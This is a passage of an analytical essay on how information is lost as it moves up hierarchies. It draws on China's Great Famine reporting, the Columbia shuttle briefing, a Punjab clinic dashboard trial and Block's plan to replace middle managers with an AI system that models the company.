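Provincial leaders differed in how much they could gain by pleasing Beijing, which allows a rough version of the incentive test. Below the Politburo came the full members of the party's Central Committee, and below them the alternate members. As *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011) summarises, alternate members could realistically hope to become full members, but full members had little chance of rising further because the Politburo had only about 20 seats and veterans of the party's early wars held most of them.

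Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by the rank of their leaders. Provinces led by an alternate member had an excess grain procurement rate about 3% higher than those led by a full member, and an excess death rate higher by about 1.11 per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculated that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These numbers are provisional. The *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the 2011 article may contain errors, including inaccurate reports of the statistical models behind some estimates. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a method that depends less on choosing the right control variables. It compared officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been similar in most other respects, and again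 found a difference in procurement, which was especially large near the line. This supports the 2011 finding, though the same researcher produced both.

Both studies measure how much grain a province took from its peasants, not how much it misreported its harvest. An ambitious leader might have extracted grain ruthlessly and still reported the harvest correctly. But the studies do show that career incentives differed enough between provinces to affect behaviour, and an official who wanted to look productive could send more grain, claim a larger harvest, or do both.

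### Inferring who knew from who acted

No record exists of what Mao or the provincial leaders privately believed in 1959, so Fan and colleagues infer it from what each did with grain. They call this version of the knowledge test "revealed knowledge".

Beijing set the net amount of grain that each province had to send out or was due to receive. It also controlled sell-back until 1958, when it let the provinces distribute whatever grain remained after they had met their obligations. If provincial leaders knew that peasants were starving, sell-back should have risen most in the worst-hit provinces. If Beijing knew, it should have required those provinces to send out less grain.

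The researchers used provincial data from 1954 to 1966 and let the relationship with famine severity vary by year. When they measured severity by how far a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, they found the following results.

| Change for each 100 tons of lost harvest | Grain sent out of the province | Grain sold back to peasants |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | 28 tons less | 22 tons more |
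| 1956 (floods) | 29 tons less | 26 tons more |
| 1959 | no reliable change | 15 tons more |
| 1960 | no reliable change | 11 tons more |
| 1961 | 12 tons less | 5 tons more |

So the provinces were responding by 1959, but Beijing did not respond until 1961. By then about 14 million people had died, according to the paper's estimates of 4.08 million in 1959 and 10.12 million in 1960.

Because famine statistics are of doubtful quality, Fan and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other measures: official death rates, the number of people from each birth year still alive in the 1990 census, and child deaths that about 460,000 women reported in a 1988 survey. On all three, the provinces with the worst famine sent out more grain in 1959. The sell-back result is less uniform than Fan and colleagues claim. With official death rates, the 1959 relationship is only weakly significant, and it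 loses significance when they control for how radical each province was. The census and survey measures support the sell-back result more firmly.

Provincial leaders' actions are better evidence of what they knew than anything they might have said afterwards, because giving relief was risky. They drew on local granaries that formally belonged to the central government, and Li Xiannian, a vice premier at the time, later remarked that officials commonly used this grain without telling Beijing. To do so they had to misstate their stocks. Fan and colleagues suggest that fear of discovery kept the relief small. The concealment would then have caused deaths in two ways, by keeping Beijing's grain away and by limiting how much local grain the provinces dared to use.

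The inference about Beijing is weaker. Unchanged transfers show that Beijing was ignorant only if it would and could have cut them had it known. Fan and colleagues point to the flood years as evidence for both conditions. Hubei, for example, sent 370,000 tons to other regions in 1953 but received 450,000 tons after the 1954 floods. But the 1958 reform that gave provinces control of sell-back also fixed the amount of grain each province owed or was due, based on 1957 levels, and told provinces to manage on their own unless there was a catastrophe. Transfers might have stayed the same in 1959 partly because the new rules were meant to keep them fixed. The flood years can't rule this out because they came before the reform.

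### Quotas that could not adjust

Another explanation of the famine does not depend on anyone lying. Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, find that in 1959 China still produced almost three times as much food as its people needed to survive, and that regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the usual pattern. They blame an inflexible procurement system, in which the government set each region's quota by past production because it had difficulty collecting new information and responding to it.

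They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. In a normal year, region A produces 225 tons and region B produces 150. One year in five, both produce 20% less. The expected harvests are 216 and 144 tons, or 360 in total, so a government that wants to treat everybody equally plans for 120 tons each. Every year it takes 96 tons from A and 24 from B and gives the city 120.

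In a normal year region A keeps 129 tons and region B keeps 126. In a bad year A harvests 180 tons, still hands over 96 and keeps 84, while B harvests 120, hands over 24 and keeps 96. Both regions fall below subsistence, and A, the more productive one, is hungrier, yet the total harvest of 300 tons is exactly enough for everyone. People starve because the quota can't change with the harvest, even though in the example no official has lied and the planner doesn't favour the city.

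This is close to bandwidth loss. China was large, its roads and telephones were poor, and the government lacked the staff to collect harvest data quickly. But Meng and colleagues also mention that neither local leaders nor peasants had an incentive to report truthfully, which is partly why the government relied on past production. The rigidity was therefore partly a defence against motivational loss. A government that cannot trust this year's reports may reasonably ignore them all, including the accurate ones.

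The two accounts explain different facts.

| Fact | Inflated reports | Rigid quotas |
|---|---|---|
| More productive regions had higher death rates | Only if they also exaggerated more, or lost more through exaggeration | Yes |
| Procurement followed harvests in most years but not in 1959 or 1960 | Yes | Not without something else that changed in 1959 |
| The area sown with grain fell by about 10% in 1959 | Yes | No |
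| Grain exports reached a record in 1959 | Yes | Only if export plans were equally rigid |

Fan and colleagues plotted grain procurement against changes in provincial harvests for each year from 1954 to 1962. In seven of the nine years, procurement fell by 0.17 to 0.31 tons for each ton that a province's harvest fell. In 1959 and 1960 there was no reliable relationship. The system could evidently adjust, since it did so before and after the worst of the famine. But even in the seven years when it adjusted, it cut procurement by only about a quarter of a shortfall, so peasants could lose a lot of food while the system was working normally.

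The fall in sown area is harder to explain by rigid quotas. Fan and colleagues report that Mao and other leaders were worrying about what to do with all the grain, and that Mao proposed planting less so that the land could recover. Local governments carried this out in 1959. Part of the fall must have come from a loss of farm labor, since the paper also describes tens of millions of workers leaving the fields for industry. But leaders who expected a shortage would hardly have proposed planting less.

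The accounts are compatible, and Meng and colleagues say that misreporting could make their mechanism more severe. Suppose, in their example, that region A's leaders boast about a good year and Beijing raises the quota from 96 to 116 tons. In the next bad year, A keeps 64 tons instead of 84. More flexibility would not necessarily have helped, since a government that adjusts quickly to false figures starts taking too much grain sooner. That may be what happened in 1958, when Beijing replaced fixed yields with estimates just as the estimates became unreliable. Exaggeration probably caused much of the size and length of the error, while the quota system probably did more to determine which peasants went hungry.

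### Whether Beijing was ignorant

Both accounts assume that the central government would have acted on better information. Some historians doubt it.

The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports from the countryside, some handwritten, and knew what was happening. At a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, Mao told the party to procure up to a third of all the grain, far more than before. In *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou (2016) concludes from Chinese state archives that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that leaders deliberately ignored it.

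If this is right, the transfers show indifference, and better reports would have saved fewer people. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were Mao's political base, that their mass death threatened his position, and that he reversed most of his policies in 1961. Their argument concerns what would have been rational for him, and the reversal shows only that he eventually found the consequences unacceptable.

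The order of March 1959 fits either view. Mao's officials had assured him that the 1958 harvest was at least 375 million tons. Taking a third of that would have left 250 million tons, more than the entire real harvest of about 200 million. But Mao had also received reports of starvation, which gave him reason to question the 375 million. The evidence seems to me to suggest that Beijing had heard of local hunger, badly misjudged its scale, and did little to find out more. If so, information was lost on the way up, and the leadership helped to cause the loss.

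### Why Beijing did not discount the figures

Beijing discounted the grain reports, but by far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, sent Mao an estimate of 425 million tons that allowed for local exaggeration, with 375 million as the worst case. The 22 provinces in the table grew about 93% of the real harvest and had together claimed 417 million tons. If Tan was working from similar claims, he had removed only a small part of the exaggeration.

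Beijing would have had difficulty correcting the reports with a discount, because provinces exaggerated by different amounts. If it had known that the 22 provinces together reported 2.25 times their real harvest, it could have divided every figure by 2.25 and got the right total. But Shandong's harvest would still have appeared 81% too large, and Jilin's would have appeared half its real size. A uniform discount also understates the harvest of the most honest province, so a provincial leader who expects one has a reason to exaggerate as much as his neighbours.

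In the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", a supervisor knows that workers shade their reports towards his opinion and corrects for it, so his decisions are not systematically biased. Fan and colleagues think that wishful thinking kept Mao from making this correction. Mao also believed that some competition over sputniks was good for morale, which gave him a reason to tolerate claims he did not fully believe.

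The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao in a letter at a party meeting in Lushan that officials were falsifying yields. The letter did not mention famine. Mao purged him. Fan and colleagues date the meeting to November 1959, but it took place in July, so officials knew what had happened to Peng before they reported that autumn's harvest. Peng did not depend on the grain bureaucracy for his position, and Downs hoped that reports like his would bypass the middle levels. After Mao punished him, every other official was safer staying silent than reporting honestly.

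### Channels outside the hierarchy

Beijing had few other ways to check the reports. In a market, a grain shortage raises prices even if no official reports it, but Beijing had banned private grain markets and set prices itself. State newspapers filled their pages with "sputniks", as claims of record harvests were called. When central leaders toured the provinces, local officials staged what they saw.

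Even the few warnings that got through did not lead to an independent check. In 1959 some local officials reported grain shortages. The central government showed concern and asked the same officials to find a solution. Several months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had worsened.

The closing of these channels does not fully explain the failure. Private markets had been closed since 1953, but Beijing still learned of the floods of 1954 and 1956 in time to send grain. One likely difference is that nobody had to take the blame for a flood. A provincial leader could report one without criticising Mao or admitting that he had inflated his last harvest, whereas reporting a poor harvest during the Leap implied both. A hierarchy without independent channels may therefore work well enough for years, as long as the bad news it carries embarrasses nobody.

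In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders covered up the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao heard of it on 24 October 1960. He then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan. A visit that long is much harder to stage than a short tour. Fan and colleagues credit it with showing the leadership how much officials had inflated yields. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million, even though the average peasant was left with less of the harvest in 1961 than in any of the three years before.

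## Format and attention: the Columbia slide and a dashboard experiment in Pakistan

Chinese officials sent Beijing false figures, but readers can also miss a true figure if a report doesn't make it prominent enough. In January 2003, engineers assessing damage to the American space shuttle Columbia put the fact that undermined their assessment in the last line of a slide. In Pakistan, researchers measured what happened when senior health officials saw attendance figures for rural clinics, with the worst clinics marked in red.

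### Foam on the wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the foam had breached the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the breach and melted the aluminium inside. Columbia broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

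Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after the launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to assess the damage. Boeing analysts estimated that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, and had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second.

They then used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply a projectile will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The predicted depth is proportional to the projectile's diameter and also depends on its shape, density and speed. Engineers had checked Crater against tests that fired pieces of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. It had predicted more damage than those tests produced, so they considered it conservative.

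At 1,920 cubic inches, the foam was 640 times larger than the largest test piece. A piece of the same shape with 640 times the volume is about 8.6 times as wide, so at the same speed Crater predicts a hole 8.6 times as deep. Nobody had checked whether Crater still overpredicted damage at that size. For Columbia, it predicted damage deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in the small tests and ignores the denser lower layer of each tile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated that the foam was 400 times larger than the test pieces.

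### The last line of the slide

On 24 January the team briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave engineering support to the flight. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, analysed the slide, and the board printed his analysis in its report.

The slide arranged 11 short sentences on six levels, counting the title. According to the upper lines, Crater had overpredicted penetration, and soft foam needs a lot of energy to get through a tile's hard coating. Further down was the statement that foam could get through if it was heavy and fast enough, and could then do significant damage. Near the bottom came "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database". The last line, indented beneath that, listed the two volumes, 1,920 and 3 cubic inches, but not their ratio.

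Tufte proposed a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". It has nine words, the same number as the original, so lack of space does not explain why the slide opened with reassurance. A reader who knew only the original title would have believed that the test data were good news. The format also did harm by ranking the slide's contents, which made the question of whether the tests applied at all a detail of a detail. Tufte also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill everyone on board.

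An hour after the briefing, Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, condensed the material further in a spoken summary for the Mission Management Team, the senior group responsible for the flight. He did not show the charts.

| Record of 24 January | What it conveyed about the limits of the analysis |
|---|---|
| The team's 40-minute briefing, 7:00 a.m. | The team did not know where the foam had hit, and the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces |
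| McCormack's summary, about three minutes, 8:00 a.m. | There was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, the place it hit and the angle |
| Log entry, 8:59 a.m. | There "appears" to be no safety issue |
| Official minutes of the 8:00 a.m. meeting | The minutes did not mention the foam strike |

McCormack passed on some doubt about the numbers that went into Crater, but not the doubt about whether Crater applied to so large a piece. He described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool". Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair before the next flight, and he answered "Right". Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis.

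This is the uncertainty absorption that Simon and March described. McCormack correctly reported the engineers' conclusion that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the crew, but he left out how little the analysis could show. According to the board's report, as excerpted by Spaceflight Now, the engineers should have given managers a range of uncertainty, using tools that NASA routinely used, and managers should have demanded one.

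### How much the slide explains

The slide can't be wholly to blame, although Tufte's reading of it has become a standard warning against slides. The Mission Management Team heard McCormack's summary without the charts, so in that meeting the layout could have misled its members only through him, and he had just spent 40 minutes with engineers who stressed the uncertainties aloud. Tufte notes that the slides also circulated as email attachments, which some managers may have opened.

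The slide also dealt with the wrong part of the wing. It covered the tiles, but the fatal breach was in a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, the material that protects the leading edge. The team had used a similar formula for those panels, which engineers had tested in 1984 by firing ice cylinders of roughly 2¼ cubic inches. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not get through. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, and the board found that the managers never received a full account of the assumptions behind it. A better title on the tile slide would have helped mainly by making readers suspicious of both formulas.

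Design Observer (2003), a design magazine, published a complaint that Tufte was again blaming bad information design, as he had in his analysis of the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. Tufte answers in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* that two review boards read hundreds of NASA slide decks and both judged technical reports better for engineering work. But both boards were examining an agency that had just lost a shuttle, and neither could compare NASA's decisions based on slides with similar decisions based on reports. Their judgement is informed, but it doesn't tell us how often a written report would have changed a manager's mind.

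### Requests for photographs

The engineers' wish for photographs of the wing in orbit, which military cameras might have supplied, also failed to reach the managers. The evidence of motives is much stronger in this case. NASA's engineers and managers made three requests for images. On 22 January Ham asked several managers whether anybody had a "requirement" for images, and none could identify one, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA then withdrew the request to the military about 90 minutes after making it.

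Contractors' managers had told the team that only a "mandatory need" would justify images. When investigators later asked what that meant, most members shrugged. To get photographs, the team had to show that the damage was dangerous, but it needed the photographs to find that out. The team discussed adding a slide about images to its briefing but dropped the idea.

Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his superiors of the instruction on NASA's safety posters to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other team members thought colleagues and managers might ridicule them if they raised contrary views. The answer to the knowledge test is clearly yes for Rocha, because he wrote down what he then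 held back.

Motives also affected what engineers elsewhere passed on. Bob Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, simulated landings with two flat tyres, a possible result of damage near the landing gear. He sent the worst results to his own managers and a few selected engineers, and the favourable ones to a much wider group. Motivational loss would produce this pattern, in which bad news reaches fewer people. Fear need not have caused it, since people also tend to share results that settle a worry and hold back those that might start one.

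The channel's limits also contributed to the loss of the image request. Rocha sent it through the engineering department instead of the mission's own chain of command, so managers treated it as merely something engineers would like to have. The team took the refusal as an answer to its own request, although it was partly an answer to someone else's. Nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do. Better routing would have fixed some of these problems even if nobody had shown more courage.

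The managers had their own reasons not to look further. If the foam strike was dangerous, NASA's rules required it to delay the next flight, which would have threatened the International Space Station's schedule. Ham was due to help run that flight. She also told colleagues that there was little anybody could do about damage in orbit, a belief that makes bad news seem useless. By the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis had begun, managers had shared their view that the strike was harmless.

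The managers' limited attention was partly their own choice. NASA's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day of the flight, but it met five times in 16 days. At the meeting of 21 January, it discussed a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before the foam. A capacity test that only gave the managers more time might have recovered little of the lost information, since they were not using the time they had.

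### What the Columbia record leaves open

The board admitted that it "labored to understand" why the engineers never took their concerns directly to the managers. The engineers explained themselves after seven people had died, when fear of ridicule and respect for the chain of command were easier to admit than a failure to see the danger. Some may have been persuaded that the crew was safe. Rocha became more comfortable after talking to two Boeing analysts on 26 January, and the next day every engineer at a meeting in Houston agreed that the crew was safe, although they knew that many colleagues still wanted photographs.

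We also can't tell from the slide why its writer chose a reassuring title. The writer may have been reporting a true finding about small test pieces, or may have known what the managers already thought, and the nine-word title would have been the same in either case.

It is also uncertain whether the managers would have acted if the figure of 640 had been at the top. In their emails of 22 January, Ham and other senior managers correctly saw that the question was whether the foam had enough energy to cause a burn-through, and they named the leading edge as a critical area. They understood the danger in general terms but did not follow it up. A prominent 640 might have changed that by showing them that no test supported the reassurance they were relying on. But a manager who believes that nothing can be done may not be alarmed even by that number.

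One correction did get through. Rocha noticed that McCormack's summary had left Ham with the impression that the analysis was finished, and he pointed this out by email. McCormack corrected it at the next meeting, on 27 January, along with the news that the last case had also turned out safe, so nobody had a reason to withhold it. This suggests that the ordinary reporting chain could correct a hasty summary when the missing information was welcome.

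### Too many warnings

NASA also had the opposite problem, because its records held so many warnings that none stood out. Its list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards to the shuttle, and the board found that 4,222 of them, or 78%, could destroy the vehicle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, which allowed it to fly with hazards it could not design away. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

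A label that covers 78% of a list does little to guide a reader. Suppose an official can check 10 items out of 100. If 20 of the 100 are serious, a random choice finds 2 of them on average, whereas a reliable label lets the official use all 10 checks on serious items. If 78 are serious, a random choice already finds about 8, so the label adds only about 2. Labels help most when they are rare, so whoever sets the threshold for labeling also decides how the reader's time is spent.

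Another of NASA's databases left out some foam strikes because of its format. It recorded a strike only if managers had declared it an "in-flight anomaly", so anyone who searched it for a trend would have found fewer strikes than had happened and could have missed the trend, even if no one had hidden anything.

### Red clinics in Punjab

The Columbia case can't show how much difference the display made, because nobody can rerun the flight with a better slide. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to such a comparison, using government clinics in rural Punjab, Pakistan. Before the programme, the researchers found doctors present at only 22% of clinics during opening hours, and only 23% of clinics had received their required monthly inspection.

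The provincial government replaced inspectors' paper forms with a smartphone app that sent their findings to a central database. J-PAL's *Personalities and Public Sector Performance in Pakistan*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports a sample of 850 health facilities in 35 districts. The researchers randomly chose half of the districts to receive the app. The app recorded the time and place of each report, and inspectors had to photograph the staff they marked as present. This made it harder for them to file reports from home or claim that absent staff were present. The app therefore dealt with a motive to misreport at the bottom of the reporting chain, as well as with slow reporting.

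After six months with the app, inspectors were visiting clinics 104% more often than in districts without it. After a year the difference was 43.8% and no longer statistically significant. Callen and colleagues found no clear evidence that the extra inspections raised attendance among clinic staff overall. They found signs of an increase among doctors, but these depended on the method of analysis. The increase may have come from officials assigning more doctors to rural clinics, rather than from each doctor coming to work more often.

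The researchers also tested the display. Senior officials saw the inspectors' findings on an online dashboard, which marked a clinic in red if more than three of its seven assigned staff were absent. J-PAL's summary gives the threshold as three or more. In the districts with the app, marking a clinic in red raised later attendance by doctors by 75%. From a starting rate of 22%, that relative increase would bring attendance to about 39%, so in most clinics a visitor would still not have found a doctor.

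The test comes close to isolating attention because the dashboard gave officials the same data for red and unmarked clinics. A clinic with four absentees has almost the same problem as one with three, and the officials' pay, superiors and power to discipline doctors did not change with the colour. If officials had already been reading all the figures closely, the red marking would have added no information. The increase suggests that they had been overlooking clinics they were willing to do something about.

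The effect may be smaller than it appears. A lottery decided which districts got the app, but whether a clinic turned red depended on its own staff absences. A clinic inspected on an unusually bad day will tend to look better at the next visit even if officials do nothing, so the most convincing comparison is between clinics just above and just below the threshold. Officials may also have spent less time on unmarked clinics to deal with the red ones, in which case the gap between the two groups would overstate the gain for the province as a whole.

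The red cells may also have put a little pressure on officials to act. An official who ignores one number among hundreds can claim not to have noticed it, but that excuse is harder to make when the number is in a red cell that colleagues can also see. The trial can't separate this pressure from the effect of drawing attention to the number, but it does rule out new data as the explanation.

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that flagging improved overall attendance by 27%, while Callen and colleagues give a figure of 75% for doctors. These may cover different groups of staff or different stages of the research.

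### What officials could not act on

An inspector being trained to use the app told Ali Hasanain, one of the researchers, that it was useless to him. According to Dawn, he already knew who was absent but could not reprimand them because politicians protected them. In the researchers' interviews, 44% of senior officials said a politician had interfered in the previous year when they tried to punish an employee. Officials in the constituencies with the least political competition reported about four such cases each, roughly twice as many as officials in the most competitive ones.

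In these clinics, somebody low in the hierarchy already had the information, and sending it up helped only if the person at the top had more power over the doctor than the inspector did. A better display can therefore fix cases where the reader would act but hasn't noticed the problem, but it won't help a reader who has noticed and can't act or, like some of Columbia's managers, believes that nothing can be done.

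A display also can't show what nobody has found out. The Debris Assessment Team did not know where the foam had hit the wing. To find out, they needed photographs, which required a manager to commit money and flight time based on a suspicion. More briefing time would have helped with the doubts the engineers had already put into words, but it would have done less for the slide about images, which they had dropped before anybody limited their time.

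### Who decides what to mark

Tufte objects to the red, yellow and green codes that government agencies like, because a colour hides the number behind it and makes a judgement look more certain than it is. He would rather show readers the evidence and add the colour as a separate comment. The Punjab dashboard was close to this, since officials could see the figures as well as the marks. If it had shown colours instead of figures, a clinic missing only its doctor would have looked fine, because six of its seven staff were present.

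The dashboard also differed from the Columbia slide in who decided what stood out. The engineer who wrote the slide chose its title and could have been influenced by what the managers wanted to hear. In Punjab the researchers set a rule in advance, so an inspector who disliked giving bad news could not make a red clinic look milder once he had entered the absences. NASA could have used a similar rule for Crater. Whenever the projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, the program could have printed, above its result, that no test had covered that size. Engineers would not have needed courage to report the limit, and readers would have seen it first. The warning might still have been left out of a three-minute spoken summary.

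A rule can't choose what to keep in a three-minute summary, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. In a briefing transcript on SpaceRef, a mission official explained that "the important things" from the engineers' meetings would go up to the Mission Management Team. A person, or a language model with limited attention of its own, still has to decide which things are important.

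Flagging rules also create a motive to misreport. If four absences turn a clinic red and three do not, an inspector who wants to protect a clinic with four absences need only mark one absent person as present. He had less reason to do this when his figures went into a table that few senior officials read closely. The photographs in the Punjab app therefore matter more once the dashboard has flags, because they make false attendance harder to record.

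## Block's plan to replace middle managers with AI

At NASA, Don McCormack had about three minutes to tell senior managers what engineers had spent 40 minutes explaining to him. Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, wants to do without middle managers like him. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, explained the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026). An AI system would keep an up-to-date picture of the company and answer anyone's questions about it, so employees would no longer pass information up through layers of managers.

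Both men have a stake in the idea. Sequoia invested in Block years ago, and Botha is Block's lead independent director, according to Payments Dive, a trade publication. Block has also launched a platform that offers its AI tools to other companies.

### Span of control and the "world model"

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers who shared a tent had a leader, ten such groups made a century of 80, and further levels made a legion of about 5,000. Each commander gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. The army needed so many levels because one person can lead only three to eight others, a limit called the span of control. Each added level slows information down. Companies such as Spotify and Zappos tried looser structures, but Dorsey and Botha think none of them had another way to route information among thousands of people.

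They believe AI now provides one. Block's employees work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record. In the Sequoia podcast episode *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey lists Slack messages, emails, code, documents and recorded meetings. A language model would read these records and maintain a "world model" of the company, covering what each team is building, what is blocking it and where resources are going.

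Another model would describe Block's customers, based on their payments. If a restaurant's cash was running low before a seasonal dip, the system could offer it a short-term loan before the owner went looking for one. If the system couldn't make an offer because Block lacked some capability, the company would learn from that failure what to develop next. Product managers would then need to guess less about what customers want.

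Three roles replace the management layers. Individual contributors build and run things. Directly responsible individuals own a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as the loss of merchants in one part of the market, and can draw on several teams to solve it. Player-coaches train others while still doing the work themselves.

### The cuts and the results so far

In February 2026 Block cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000 (Fortune, 2026). Dorsey said on the podcast that the decision took less than three weeks. A small group worked out how many people Block needed to keep its services running, comply with regulators, and grow while it rebuilt itself. He admitted they had made mistakes and had kept some spare staff to allow for them.

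Dorsey also said that at most about five people stood between him and any employee. He wanted two or three by the end of the year and ideally none, so that the whole company would report to him. The table shows how many people each manager would have to lead in a company of 6,000 if all spans were equal.

| People between the chief executive and the most distant employee | People each manager leads |
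|---|---|
| 5 | about 4 |
| 3 | 8 or 9 |
| 2 | about 18 |
| 0 | 6,000 |

With three intermediaries between the chief executive and each employee, managers would need spans only just above the essay's limit, so Block could probably get that far with ordinary management. With none, a chief executive who spent 40 hours a week only on employees would have 24 seconds a week for each. The limit varies, however. For example, Munis (2026), in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, reports that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager.

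Nine months after the cuts, Block still only aspired to have two or three levels, according to Xataka's *Jack Dorsey acaba de explicar por qué despidió a 4.000 personas*, a Spanish account of Dorsey's interview with the Harvard Business Review. Somebody still had to check that what Block built fitted its values and strategy.

Block's financial results have been good. International Business Times Australia's *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat* reports gross profit of $3.24 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Adjusted operating income nearly doubled to $923 million. Unadjusted operating income rose only 5%, to $428 million, because of $435 million in contingencies, restructuring and other charges.

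These figures are little evidence of whether information flows better, because a company that stops paying 4,000 people will usually look more profitable for a while, whether or not its chief executive is better informed. The Decoder, a technology news site, traces the cuts to hiring during the pandemic, an earlier cap on headcount, and the separate structures that Dorsey had mistakenly built for Square and Cash App. Merging duplicate structures can improve the flow of information without any AI.

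Block (2026) also announced that production code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. If Block cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, the total number of changes rose by about half. Dorsey says that coding tools improved noticeably in December 2025, so the increase may reflect faster programming rather than better coordination.

A better test of the plan would be to compare how long faults known to engineers took to reach Dorsey before and after the cuts. Block's published results don't include this measure.

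### Hierarchy as a way to save attention

Economic theory gives the plan some support. *Communication and Influence*, a theoretical paper on networks, separates research on strategic messages that nobody can directly verify from research on communication that is itself costly. The first roughly corresponds to motivational loss and the second to bandwidth loss. Dorsey and Botha's essay deals almost entirely with costly communication.

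In Dewatripont and Bolton's model, from *The firm as a communication network* (1994), communication takes time because people have to absorb what others send them. People who specialise in one type of information absorb it faster, so a firm gains by dividing the work among specialists as long as this saves more time than the messages between them take. The model's efficient networks are centralised, and only overloaded people delegate tasks to subordinates.

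By that reasoning, an AI that can read a great deal at low cost removes much of the reason to delegate reading. Managers who mainly read and condense would no longer be needed, and the person at the centre could make more decisions themselves. Dorsey's ideal of 6,000 direct reports is the extreme case.

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains the layers differently. Production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists, which is efficient when it is hard to match a problem with somebody who knows the answer. Managers in this model solve problems as well as relay them. AI could make some layers unnecessary by finding the right expert quickly, but the expert must still work there. Dorsey and Botha leave novel situations and high-stakes decisions to people outside the system, so they still need the knowledge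 that Garicano assigns to specialists. If some of those specialists were among the 4,000 people who left, even a good search tool can't replace them.

### What a single reader could fix

Suppose each of 6,000 employees writes one page a week that somebody above them ought to see, and the chief executive can read 60 pages a week. She sees one page in a hundred, whether managers or software choose them. The essay's plan doesn't increase how much she can read, so it can't prevent the loss of information caused by that limit.

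The AI could choose the 60 pages better. A manager sees only part of the company, like Barndt's project staff, and may not know what matters to other teams. A system with access to every team's records might detect that one team's minor delay blocks another team's launch. It would also choose what to include only once, whereas a chain of managers does so at every level.

The other 5,940 pages would remain available for questions. Block's employees could ask the system directly instead of passing questions down through a manager. Board members could too, and Dorsey would like them to do so between quarterly meetings. This would recover some detail that summaries leave out.

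Questions help only if someone thinks to ask them. If Linda Ham had asked such a system whether Columbia's damage could wait until after landing, it might have answered yes, as McCormack did, because that was the engineers' conclusion. To do better, it would have had to report, without being asked, how much larger the foam was than the test pieces. Its designers could require it to state the limits of the evidence with every conclusion, but readers in a hurry may skip those limits.

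In a company of thousands, the software would also have to rely on searches and summaries, and agents that pass notes to one another can lose information too.

### What employees write when the system is reading

On the podcast, Dorsey also claimed the plan would deal with people's motives for withholding information. He said companies rely on people to tell them things, and people don't always do so because of agendas, politics, emotions or empathy. Agendas and politics largely cover the fear of harming one's career, and withholding news out of empathy is close to the mum effect. Botha said a system could supply "ground truth" where people jockey for position.

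The system would avoid some of the information loss that motives cause, because employees write most of these records to do their work, not to impress the chief executive. A system that read everyone's email at NASA would have had Bob Daugherty's worst landing simulations as well as the favourable ones. Block's plan removes the job of the bottom manager who dropped all 50 warnings in the earlier example, so the warnings would reach the system if front-line staff had written them down.

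Staff may stop writing down their concerns if they know an AI system will read them. A system that read only sent messages would have missed the email that Rodney Rocha wrote at NASA but never sent. A system that also read drafts would have found it, but the next engineer might not write a draft if they knew the system would read it.

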